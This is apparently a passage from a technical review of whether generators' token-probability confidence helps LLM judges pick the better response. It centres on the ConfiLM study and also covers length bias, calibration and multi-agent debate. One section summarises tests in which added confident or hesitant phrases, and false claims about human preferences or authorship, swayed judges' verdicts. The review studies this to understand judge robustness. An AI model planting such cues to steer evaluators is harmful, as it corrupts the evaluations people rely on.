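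Newer and larger models also make confident errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined models that decide whether a text contains hallucinations. For GPT-6 Luna and especially GPT-6 Sol, wrong decisions, like correct ones, fell most often in the highest confidence band. These models were judging someone else's text, so the result shows only that capable models can be confidently wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that errors can be expected to persist in general, because training objectives would produce them even if the training text contained none.

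The errors matter most when a developer wants to trust only the highest scores. In the main test by Alves and Vermeersch, 81% of the answers were correct. Accepting only answers above a confidence threshold raised that to 95%, but kept only 15.4% of the answers. On the six other question sets, reaching 95% accuracy this way kept only 0.3%.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

Judges often compare responses to prompts that have no single correct answer, so a signal of correctness may not be a signal of quality. The study by Huang and colleagues comes closer to what a judge does, because it used open-ended answers graded by GPT-4. The best scores from token probabilities, entropy and variance matched those grades about as well as a weak judge, GPT-3.5, whose correlations with them were 0.55 and 0.59 for the two models tested. When the models graded their own answers, the correlations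 were only 0.15 and 0.18.

These figures are imprecise because each set has only 80 questions. For Llama 2 on MT-Bench, one of the two sets, variance had a correlation of 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.69. The reported correlations are also positive for entropy, although higher entropy should mean a worse answer, so they apparently show the strength of each relationship but not its direction.

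A more basic problem is that both this study and the AUROC figures above compare answers to different questions. Suppose a model has a confidence of about 0.95 on easy questions, which it usually gets right, and about 0.75 on hard ones, which it usually gets wrong. Confidence would then have a high AUROC just by separating hard questions from easy ones. But a pairwise judge sees two responses to the same question, so knowing that the question is hard does not help it choose between them. The published figures may therefore overstate how useful confidence is for judging.

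*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) avoids this problem by using confidence to choose among several answers that one model wrote to the same question. Its score measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the tokens in the answer. The score separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than perplexity did. Token probabilities can thus reflect more than the question's difficulty, at least when every answer comes from the same model.

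When the responses come from two different generators, the most direct measure would be how often people prefer the more confident one. Xie and colleagues do not give this figure in their main results, which compare ConfiLM's verdicts with the human labels. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports a related test in which a single model scored both responses, using samples of 1,000 pairs from each dataset. The test measured how often the model assigned the higher likelihood to the response that people preferred, with and without an adjustment for length. The paper concludes that preference training does not teach models to rank responses this way, which is discouraging because such training is meant to make a model favour the responses people like.

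In creative writing, readers may prefer the less likely response, because a good story or joke may depend on a word that few of them would predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that human writing is not the text a model rates most probable, and that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range. Very improbable text is often incoherent, while very probable text can be dull or repetitive. A rule that always favours the higher score would therefore work at the low end of the range but fail at the high end. ConfiLM's human labels partly reflect vividness, so they may also favour the less likely response.

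*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) shows that predictable text can be poor. It compared two diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in many tokens at once over several rounds. When two other language models were used to measure perplexity, the same diffusion model had the lower perplexity in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. An LLM judge preferred the other model's outputs in seven comparisons and rated the two equal in the eighth. The model with the lower perplexity often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, which made its text easy to predict. These perplexities came from outside models rather than the generator, but repetition can raise a generator's own confidence in the same way.

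### Longer responses

Length can make confidence look like a better guide to quality than it is. Averaging the token probabilities does not fully remove the effect of length. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after position 20. The rise must level off, because a log-probability cannot exceed 0, but it still gives longer responses a higher average.

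Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, measured how strongly several confidence scores depend on response length, using four models and four question-answering datasets. The absolute rank correlation with length was 0.9 for the product of the token probabilities, 0.3 for perplexity and 0.1 for mean token entropy. Averaging over tokens therefore made the dependence on length much weaker.

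The quality labels can depend on length too. Many studies label an answer correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, and such measures often penalise long answers. Santilli and colleagues proved that label errors unrelated to the confidence score only add noise and pull its AUROC toward 0.5. If the errors and the score both depend on length, the AUROC can be too high or too low. They confirmed the effect by using length as a confidence score. Under the word-overlap labels, length was competitive with real measures of confidence, but under labels from an LLM judge it came last.

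Their LLM judge compared short answers with a reference and showed almost no length bias. Judges of open-ended responses have no reference, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites earlier work showing that they tend to prefer longer answers. If a longer response gets both a higher average probability and a better grade, confidence will appear to predict quality even if neither the probability nor the grade depends on what the response claims. GPT-4's grades in the study by Huang and colleagues may have this length bias.

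*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) proposes fitting the trend of the confidence score against response length and subtracting it. If 100-token responses usually score 0.80 and 400-token responses usually score 0.86, a 100-token response that scores 0.84 is 0.04 above the trend, while a 400-token response that scores 0.87 is only 0.01 above it. The correction therefore ranks the shorter response as more confident, even though its raw score is lower. In tasks such as summarisation, where quality may depend on length, the method also uses quality labels to estimate how much of the trend reflects real differences in quality.

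### Differences between generators

The figures for correctness above come from separate calculations for each generator. A pairwise judge normally compares two generators, and each has its own usual level of confidence. Xie and colleagues report these average response confidences:

| Generator | MT-Bench | PandaLM test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Instruct | 0.948 | 0.940 |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 0.944 | 0.936 |
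| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.867 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.856 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.855 | 0.843 |
| Internlm2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.810 |

Changing the benchmark moved a model's average confidence by a mean of 0.014, while the highest and lowest model averages on MT-Bench differed by 0.166. A response with a confidence of 0.95 is therefore more likely to come from a Llama 2 model than from Internlm2.5, whatever its quality. The Llama 2 models are about a year older than Internlm2.5, so higher average confidence is not a sign of a newer or better model. The problem is smaller but still present in ConfiLM's data, which came from the other four models, whose averages ranged from 0.782 to 0.867.

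Pooling answers from different models can make confidence seem to predict correctness even when it doesn't for any single model. Suppose model A always scores 0.94 and answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, while model B always scores 0.78 and answers 50 of 100 correctly. Within each model, the score cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones. Over all 200 answers, its AUROC is 0.66, because the more accurate model has the higher score. If the two models' scores were swapped, the AUROC would be 0.34. A judge that learned from these answers to trust the higher score would have learned only to prefer model A, and trusting the higher score could mislead it on answers from a third model.

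One remedy is to standardise the scores within each generator:

*z* = (*u* − *m*) / *s*

Here *u* is the confidence of the response, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of confidence over many responses by the same generator. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) similarly recommends comparing a model's perplexity on its own text with that model's baseline, not with other models.

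The next table uses the MT-Bench averages for two of ConfiLM's generators and assumes a standard deviation of 0.04 for each.

| Generator | Response confidence | Usual average | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.847 | 0.867 | −0.5 |
| Internlm2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.782 | +1.0 |

Gemma's response has the higher raw confidence, but it is below Gemma's usual level, while Internlm's response is well above Internlm's usual level. After standardisation, every model's average confidence is 0, so the overall level of confidence no longer reveals which model wrote the text.

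Standardising also discards any real difference between the models. If Gemma's higher average came from answering more questions correctly, a typical Gemma response would deserve more trust than a typical Internlm response, yet both would score 0. Discarding that information is often desirable in an evaluation, because the purpose is to find out which model is better and the judge should not start out favouring one. But the information would be useful to a developer who only wants to show a user the best answer.

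The baseline also has to fit the task. Internlm2.5's average confidence was 0.028 higher on the PandaLM test set than on MT-Bench, which would shift its standardised scores by 0.7 in this example. The averages should therefore come from both generators answering the same questions with the same sampling settings. Standardising does not correct for response length or show when a confident response is wrong.

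### Reading confidence as a probability

Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce a particular wording, not how likely a claim is to be true. Several studies from 2026 found that other measures of a model's confidence mostly do not behave like consistent probabilities of truth.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested models on statements and their negations, whose probabilities should sum to 1. Qwen3.8-27B violated this rule by 0.293 when its probabilities were taken from the first answer token, and by 0.122 when it stated them in words. Jev, a model designed to return decisions with probabilities, violated it by 0.064.

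Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied a stricter test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, using forecasts about events generated from stock-return data. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. They computed the largest such profit and found substantial inconsistency. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used questions that require two steps, such as finding a person's mother and then her birthplace. They measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. In 31% of cases, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was more confident in its answer to the full question than to the second step alone, even though the second step came with the correct result of the first. They count this as a violation of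 probability theory, but some cases may reflect a factual mistake rather than an inconsistency. A model that is wrongly sure the mother is Alice, and sure where Alice was born, can be confident about the full question. It may reasonably be less sure when the second step asks where Carol, the real mother, was born.

The paper's comparison of training methods is more worrying for judging. A version of Llama-3.1-70B further trained on human feedback had an AUROC of 0.498, about chance, compared with 0.591 for the version without that training. This is only indirect evidence about response confidence because the comparison measured agreement between samples, not token probability. It also used only 200 questions per task.

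This incoherence matters most if the judge takes "87% confident" as an 87% chance of being right. Rescaling can narrow the gap between token-based confidence and observed accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch reduced the average gap from 0.11 to at most 0.02 by fitting a curve to labelled answers. The curve preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays at 0.80 and confident errors still rank as high as before.

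## Giving the confidence to a judge in its prompt, without training

The easiest way to use response confidence is to write it into the prompt of an existing judge. Xie and colleagues tried this with seven general-purpose models. Four became less accurate and three became more accurate, but nearly all the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

### The prompt and its scale of phrases

The prompt opens with ordinary instructions for an impartial judge, which tell it to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth and to ignore the order and length of the responses. The task and the two responses follow, each response with a line stating its confidence. For the raccoon example, the layout is:

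1. User instruction: describe a unique trait of the raccoon
2. Response 1: the answer about the masked face
3. The confidence of Response 1: Highly confident
4. Response 2: the answer about eyes that open while closed
5. The confidence of Response 2: Clearly confident

The judge writes a short explanation and then gives its verdict, 1 or 2. There is nothing in the prompt about what the confidence lines measure or how much weight to give them. The judge could interpret "Highly confident" as the generator's own claim, someone else's opinion of the response, or a high probability that the response is correct.

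The paper labels this layout as the prompt for training ConfiLM and does not print a separate version for the untrained judges. Its general prompt for pairwise comparison lets the judge declare a tie. If the untrained judges could do so, each tie counted against them, because the human labels contain no ties.

Xie and colleagues converted the scores to phrases because they were concerned that language models handle numbers poorly. They compared phrases with numbers only for ConfiLM, so the better format for an untrained judge is unknown. The scale has ten steps:

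| Response confidence | Phrase in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Complete doubt |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Highly uncertain |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Clearly doubtful |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Significantly doubtful |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Slightly doubtful |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Neutral |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Slightly confident |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Clearly confident |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Highly confident |
| 0.9 to 1 | Absolute confidence |

Most of this scale goes unused. The six generators that Xie and colleagues measured had average confidences between 0.78 and 0.95, so typical responses fall in the top three bands. An average token probability of 0.55 would be very low for fluent text, but it falls in the band labeled "Neutral".

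In many pairs, both responses will therefore get the same phrase. If the confidence of both responses followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04, about 64% of pairs would get identical phrases, and the judge couldn't use them to identify which response had the higher score. Scores of 0.79 and 0.81 get different phrases, even though they are closer together than 0.81 and 0.89, which get the same one.

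The phrases also make weak responses sound reliable. The raccoon answer that contradicts itself is labeled "Clearly confident", although its score of 68.89% falls under "Slightly confident" on the paper's scale. The paper does not explain the mismatch.

Models also probably don't treat such phrases as points on a stable scale. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) had seven models express their confidence in words on seven question sets, then measured how often the answers with each phrase were correct. When GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" on one question set, it was right 20 times out of 31. The ranking of phrases by accuracy differed considerably between question sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

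*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) compared phrases with how consistently a model repeated the same claim when sampled again. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the apparent stability in how the phrases ranked across tasks came from sentences with no hedging. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Both studies tested how models write these phrases, so they are only indirect evidence about how judges read them. In the prompt by Xie and colleagues, a fixed rule determines the phrase, and only the judge's interpretation can vary.

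### The Olympic 2024 test set

Xie and colleagues based their 50 Olympics instructions on the event's website, with ten each for writing, role-play, mathematics, reasoning and extraction. One is to write a news report on the men's water polo final, and another is to extract a skateboarder's country, sport and age from an article. Four models answered each instruction, which gave 300 pairs of responses.

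Two of the authors first labelled 100 samples to develop guidelines. According to the paper's appendix, two hired annotators then labelled every pair, and a third settled their disagreements. Xie and colleagues removed pairs that the annotators unanimously considered poor or too difficult to evaluate, and balanced the numbers of 1 and 2 labels. The annotators agreed on 214 of the remaining 220 pairs (97.27%).

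Such high agreement is unusual for open-ended responses, and removing the difficult pairs probably explains part of it. Response confidence may have helped the judge most on those pairs, because a judge most needs outside information when the two responses look equally good.

The guidelines asked annotators to consider confidence, among other qualities, and they may have taken this to mean how sure a response sounds. If so, the labels partly favor assertive responses, which may or may not have high token probabilities. Each dataset item also includes the computed confidence of both responses, and the paper does not report whether the annotators saw it. If they did, some labels may follow that score, and a judge could match those labels by choosing the response with the higher score.

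The three labelled pairs printed in the paper do not settle this. In all three, the annotators preferred the response with the higher confidence, but the reasons they gave were wrong facts or a misread request, never confidence. Three examples chosen for a paper are also too few to show how often the labels agree with the score. Even if the labels did follow the score, that would favour judges that can see it, so it cannot explain why most of the untrained judges did worse.

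### Results for seven untrained judges

Xie and colleagues ran each judge on the 220 pairs with and without the confidence lines, in both response orders. The table gives the F1 scores for all pairs and for mathematics alone.

| Judge | All, without | All, with | Change | Maths, without | Maths, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.653 | −0.025 | 0.857 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.677 | 0.687 | +0.010 | 0.820 | 0.761 |
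| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.637 | 0.595 | −0.042 | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.542 | 0.511 | −0.031 | 0.647 | 0.608 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.534 | 0.562 | +0.028 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.631 | 0.597 | −0.034 | 0.867 | 0.620 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.536 | 0.545 | +0.009 | 0.693 | 0.677 |

The average change is −0.012. Xie and colleagues write that confidence brings "certain performance improvements" to general judges but that these gains are unstable. Their example is GPT-4o's extraction score, which rose from 0.641 to 0.690, although GPT-4o's overall score fell. Across the seven judges and five categories, 17 scores rose and 18 fell, which supports calling the effect unstable but not calling it an improvement.

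The test set is too small to measure changes of this size. If F1 is treated roughly as accuracy, a judge that agrees with 60% of the labels has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 220) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. The real error is probably larger, because the pairs from one instruction reuse the same four responses and so are not independent.

A judge's two scores come from the same pairs, so the standard error of the difference between them depends on how many verdicts changed, which the paper does not report. If the confidence lines changed 10% of the verdicts, the standard error would be about 0.021, or about 0.030 if they changed 20%. The largest overall change, GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop of 0.042, would then be between 1.4 and 2 standard errors. The smaller changes in other judges' scores are even weaker evidence.

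Mathematics is the only category in which all seven judges' scores changed in the same direction. They fell by 0.085 on average, and Qwen2-72B's fell by 0.247. Each category has only about 44 pairs. If each judge's score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all seven would change in the same direction in at least one of five categories about 8% of the time. The judges read the same pairs, so their scores are not independent, which makes such agreement more likely than that.

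Even so, a real drop in mathematics would be plausible. A capable judge can check a calculation itself, while the average token probability is a weak indicator of whether a long solution is correct. The confidence lines would then mostly distract the judge, though they can sometimes favor the correct solution. In one printed pair about weightlifting totals, the correct solution is labeled "Absolute confidence", while the other, which adds up all the successful lifts instead of only the best ones, is labeled "Clearly confident".

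On writing, five of the seven judges improved, but the average gain of 0.032 comes almost entirely from Llama2-70B, which rose from 0.241 to 0.452. On extraction, Llama3-8B rose from 0.388 to 0.610. The 0.610 may be a copying error, because it is identical to the judge's reasoning score in the next column and the judge's overall score rose by only 0.009.

The results for PandaLM-7B, a judge trained for pairwise comparison, are another reason for caution. The paper reports an overall F1 of 0.560 in one table and 0.476 in another, although it says that PandaLM-7B used its original prompt in both experiments. This unexplained gap of 0.084 is twice the largest overall change among the seven general judges.

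### How judges react to confident and hesitant wording

More is known about how judges react when the confidence is stated in the response itself. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduces a benchmark, EMBER, that tests judges on both single answers and pairs. The pairwise test has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o inserted phrases expressing confidence or uncertainty into the responses, such as "very confidently" or "I'm not sure", using the 20 most common of each kind, and people checked that the results were natural. Five judges then tried to choose the correct response, seeing each pair in both orders.

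The table shows their accuracy in percent. In the last four columns, only one response contains an added phrase.

| Judge | No phrases | Correct one hesitant | Wrong one hesitant | Correct one confident | Wrong one confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 84.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 90.4 | 70.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 90.4 |
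| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 94.9 | 89.8 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 95.1 |

All five judges penalised hesitant wording and, to a lesser extent, confident wording, so plain statements did best. The wording affected the stronger judges much less, but GPT-4o still lost 5 points when the correct response contained a hesitant phrase.

A small average change can hide many changed verdicts. When both responses were hesitant, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, but 22.1% of its verdicts changed. The small average changes that Xie and colleagues found could likewise include many verdicts that improved and many that got worse.

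The effect can also reverse a comparison of two models. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hesitant phrases to GPT-4o's responses, the share fell to 22.8%.

A confidence line differs from these phrases in several ways. EMBER adds the same kinds of phrase to correct and incorrect responses, so the judge should ignore them, but it should give response confidence a little weight. A judge may also dislike "I'm not sure" as poor style or an unhelpful reply, whereas a separate line leaves the response unchanged. And the prompt by Xie and colleagues always includes a confidence phrase for both responses, so neither can gain an advantage by lacking one. EMBER did not test numerical confidence.

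*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a newer test, found the opposite reaction to confident wording. It made one response more assertive and measured how far the verdicts moved toward that response. With the baseline prompt, the outcome probability shifted by about 0.04 to 0.11. One alternative prompting method cut the shift to 0.02 or less, while another raised it to between 0.08 and 0.14. The tests may have found opposite reactions because an assertive style throughout a response can sound authoritative, while "very confidently" in the middle of a unit conversion sounds odd.

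The closest test on current models added claims to the judge's prompt, outside the responses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Some prompts falsely stated that up to 90% of people preferred the worse response, and others named a famous model as the worse response's author.

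Several of the decision models chose the response that these claims favoured. The decision models were more biased overall than the 2026 LLM judges, which hardly changed their verdicts even when the responses swapped places. This suggests that the large effects of added phrases on Llama-3-8B are a poor guide to how current LLM judges behave. In most of the tests, the decision models mainly changed verdicts that were already uncertain. A confidence line would also have the best chance of helping with close calls, so its benefits and risks may occur on the same pairs. But these claims, like EMBER's phrases, were designed to be irrelevant, so a judge that ignores them may resist misleading information and still be unable to use a weak but real signal.

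### Passing uncertainty from one model to another

Experiments on multi-agent debate come closer to testing that ability. In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Each model has to decide how much weight to give the others' answers, much as a judge does, although it has also given an answer of its own.

Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), in *DebUnc*, ran three-round debates between three copies of the same model. After each round, they computed the mean token entropy of every answer and converted it to a confidence from 1 to 10 by taking the reciprocal of each entropy and scaling the results to average 5. For example, entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 become confidences of 7, 5 and 3. This scale is relative to the answers being compared, so it spreads out differences that the fixed bands of Xie and colleagues could hide.

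Adding the confidences to the prompt barely changed accuracy. Mistral-7B's average over five tests rose from 0.53 to 0.54, and Llama-3-8B's stayed at 0.63. The entropy was a weak signal, with an average AUROC of 0.627.

Yoffe and colleagues then replaced the confidence score with a perfect one, giving every correct answer a 10 and every wrong answer a 1. Mistral's accuracy rose only to 0.57 and Llama's to 0.67. The models did not fully use the score even when it was always right, so a better score would not have been enough.

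Another method produced larger gains with the same perfect signal. A language model's attention weights determine how strongly each earlier token in its context influences the next token. Yoffe and colleagues increased the weights on answers with high confidence and reduced them on the others. With the perfect signal, Mistral reached 0.67 and Llama 0.72. With real entropy, the gains shrank to 0.02 and 0.01. The method requires changing the model's code, so a developer could use it only with an open-weight judge.

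A later study, *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also found small and mixed effects from adding the scores to the prompt. It gave each of four debating agents the average negative log-probability of the others' answers. The study tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks, with two arrangements for sharing answers. Average accuracy changed by −1.4 to +2.5 points. It fell for the smallest model in both arrangements and rose for the other three.

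In that study, the task closest to judging used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between responses. Adding the scores lowered accuracy on this task in five of eight comparisons, by up to 6.3 points, and raised it in three. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the scores from their own, more elaborate debate method, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points in the four cases they tested, less than the usual variation between runs.

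*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) reports the most encouraging results. GPT-4o-mini debated with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 on four sets of questions. Lin and Hooi computed confidence from only the tokens of the final answer, then used separate questions from the same set to adjust the scores to match observed accuracy. Their debate system picks the more confident agent's answer at the end, which would improve its results even if the agents ignored the scores. The accuracy of each individual agent is therefore more informative, and it rose in all 16 comparisons, by 3.2 points on average.

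Several features of that experiment could explain why it succeeded where others did not. The models were mostly larger, the score left out the reasoning before the answer, and the adjustment made the scores meaningful as probabilities. The debaters were also two different models. If each model's scores were adjusted separately, they may have partly indicated which model was usually right on that kind of question. On general-knowledge questions where Phi-4 corrected GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4's average confidence was 81.0 and GPT-4o-mini's was 71.6.

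Lin and Hooi also got a gain without token probabilities, by having the models state their own confidence from 0 to 100 and adjusting those numbers in the same way. Individual accuracy again rose in all 16 comparisons, by 3.3 points on average. A developer whose provider doesn't share token probabilities could try stated confidence instead. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) goes further and trains models to state a calibrated confidence from 0 to 10, using agreement among repeated answers to set the initial targets.

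Nearly all of these debate questions have short answers that are either right or wrong, so a developer can fit the adjustment to known results. Fitting it for open-ended responses would require human judgments of quality.

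## Training a judge to use response confidence

A judge trained on examples can learn what a line such as "Highly confident" means and how much weight it deserves, which an untrained judge has to guess. Xie and colleagues trained two copies of Llama3-8B-Instruct on the same human verdicts, one with the confidence lines in its prompts and one without. The copy with the lines, called ConfiLM, reached an F1 of 0.621 on the Olympics test set, compared with 0.582 for the copy without them. If F1 is read as accuracy, the difference is about nine of the 220 pairs.

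### Building the training set

Xie and colleagues sampled 150 training instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 general requests. Gemma-1.1-7B, Internlm2.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B answered each one at a temperature of 0.7. The four responses to each instruction made six pairs, for a total of 900. The annotators who labelled the test set also labelled these pairs, under the same guidelines. After the same cleaning and balancing, 694 pairs remained, and the annotators had agreed on 94.96% of them.

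The cleaning removed nearly a quarter of the pairs, including those that all the annotators found too difficult to evaluate. ConfiLM was therefore not trained on these difficult pairs, where confidence may help most.

Each training example consists of the prompt with its two confidence lines, followed by the short explanation and then the verdict that the judge should produce. For the raccoon pair, the explanation is that the trait in Response 2 is incorrect and Response 1 gives the correct answer, and the verdict is 1.

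Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the desired output more probable. The usual method minimises

loss = −Σ ln *P*(*t*ᵢ | prompt, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

where *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the tokens of the explanation and verdict. The verdict is a single token, while even a brief explanation has a dozen or more, so most of the loss comes from the explanation.

The explanation also largely determines the verdict. Once the judge has written that the trait in Response 2 is incorrect, the only verdict that makes sense is 1. The confidence lines can therefore change the verdict mainly by changing the explanation. But the explanations printed in the paper mention wrong facts or a misread request, never confidence. ConfiLM may have learned to write that a low-confidence response contains errors, whether or not it has found any.

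Xie and colleagues trained ConfiLM for six epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. To train the control, they removed the confidence lines from every example, lowered the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and kept the rest of the configuration the same. The two judges therefore differ in learning rate as well as in the information they received.

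### Results on the Olympics test set

The table gives the F1 scores. Only ConfiLM saw the responses' confidence.

| Category | Untrained Llama3-8B | Control | ConfiLM | ConfiLM minus control | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.536 | 0.582 | 0.621 | +0.039 | 0.678 |
| Writing | 0.267 | 0.603 | 0.723 | +0.120 | 0.391 |
| Role-play | 0.650 | 0.573 | 0.566 | −0.007 | 0.761 |
| Mathematics | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.510 | +0.177 | 0.857 |
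| Reasoning | 0.635 | 0.628 | 0.670 | +0.042 | 0.720 |
| Extraction | 0.388 | 0.458 | 0.594 | +0.136 | 0.641 |

ConfiLM came fifth of the 12 judges overall, behind GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen2-72B. It beat two Llama models with 70 billion parameters and all three specialised judges, which is a good result for a model with 8 billion. However, the untrained judges may have lost points by declaring ties, whereas the trained ones had learned to choose 1 or 2. The comparison between ConfiLM and the control avoids that problem.

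Xie and colleagues report no significance test for their claim that the added confidence "significantly boosts evaluator performance" on out-of-distribution data. Slightly more than half of the total improvement over the untrained model (0.046 of 0.085) came from training on the human verdicts without any confidence.

In writing, training alone raised the score from 0.267 to 0.603, and confidence added 0.120. ConfiLM had the highest writing score of all 12 judges, and the control had the second highest. Xie and colleagues suggest that untrained judges do badly here because they can assess reasoning from what they already know but lack a comparable basis for judging creative work. Unlike the other judges, the trained ones had also seen hundreds of verdicts by the same annotators, so they could pick up those annotators' taste in writing.

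The mathematics scores are harder to interpret. The control scored 0.333, although choosing at random would match about half of the labels. If the labels are evenly split and F1 is averaged over the two verdicts, a judge that always picks the first response would match half of the labels and still score exactly 0.333. Its F1 would be 0.667 for the verdict "response 1" (precision 0.5, recall 1) and 0 for "response 2".

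The paper does not specify how it averages F1, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, much of the 0.177 gain in mathematics comes from verdicts being less one-sided, and only a little comes from more verdicts being correct. It would also explain why the five category gains average 0.094 when the overall gain is only 0.039. Uneven category sizes cannot produce that gap. One-sided verdicts in a single category lower that category's F1 a lot but hardly affect the F1 for all pairs, so the overall gain is a better guide than the category gains.

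Both trained judges were also worse at mathematics than the model they started from, which scored 0.693. The short explanations in the training examples may be the cause, because they only state which answer is wrong, while an untrained judge can work through a calculation before giving its verdict. ConfiLM lost about half as much as the control. It probably didn't do so by using confidence to spot bad calculations, because the confidence lines lowered the mathematics scores of all seven untrained judges, including this same Llama model.

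### Confidence as a number

Xie and colleagues also trained a version of ConfiLM that received each confidence as a number instead of a phrase. Its F1 was 0.505, compared with 0.621 for the version with phrases. It also scored 0.077 (about 17 pairs) below the control, which received no confidence information.

The result is consistent with the concern about numbers that motivated the use of phrases. But a judge that simply didn't understand the numbers could have ignored them and matched the control. The numbers must therefore have done some harm, unless the low score was due to chance or unsuitable training settings.

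Memorisation is one possible cause. A confidence given to two or three decimal places is nearly unique to its response, so over six passes through 694 examples a model can learn to associate particular numbers with particular verdicts, which doesn't help it judge new pairs. Phrases leave less opportunity for this because the same few labels recur across the examples.

If bad luck was the cause, the result casts doubt on the main finding, because it would mean that two training runs with nearly the same information can differ by 0.116, three times the gain that Xie and colleagues attribute to confidence. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show whether it was, but the paper gives only one score for each version.

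### Retraining on 600 examples

To test ConfiLM on familiar data, Xie and colleagues set aside 94 of the 694 Alpaca pairs and retrained both judges on the other 600.

| Test set | Untrained Llama3-8B | Control | ConfiLM | ConfiLM minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 Alpaca pairs | 0.518 | 0.585 | 0.581 | −0.004 |
| 220 Olympics pairs | 0.519 | 0.535 | 0.577 | +0.042 |

Confidence made no difference on the Alpaca pairs and gave about the same gain as before on the Olympics pairs. Xie and colleagues had predicted this pattern. The judge needs the extra information only on unfamiliar material, because its training is enough for familiar material.

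Ninety-four pairs are too few to establish that pattern. The two gains differ by 0.046, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.055 if ConfiLM and the control disagree on a fifth of the pairs in each set. The result is compatible with confidence helping equally on both sets or not helping on either.

The Olympics pairs also differ from the training pairs only in subject matter. The same four generators wrote the responses and the same annotators labelled them. The paper does not test ConfiLM on responses from a new generator, where the way it learned to use the confidence phrases might no longer work. For instance, most responses from the two Llama 2 models would be labelled "Absolute confidence" whatever their quality.

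When trained on 94 fewer examples (14% of the training data), ConfiLM's Olympics score fell from 0.621 to 0.577 and the control's fell from 0.582 to 0.535. Both drops are larger than the gain from confidence, which was 0.039 with the full training data. Losing that much data could have some effect, but the size of the drops suggests that the original scores were partly due to luck.

The untrained model's score also differs, at 0.519 here and 0.536 in the main results, although the model, test set and no-confidence setting appear to be the same. Xie and colleagues used greedy decoding for open-weight judges, which should give nearly identical verdicts each time. The unexplained difference of 0.017 is almost half the main gain. Compared with 0.536, the retrained control's score shows no improvement on the Olympics pairs.

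### The rugby report

Xie and colleagues illustrate the benefit of confidence with the two rugby news reports described earlier. According to the instruction, Australia beat Ireland 40–7 in a women's quarter-final on 29 July 2024. ConfiLM chose Response 1, which is "Highly confident" (0.865) on the paper's scale. GPT-4o and the control chose Response 2, which is "Clearly confident" (0.715).

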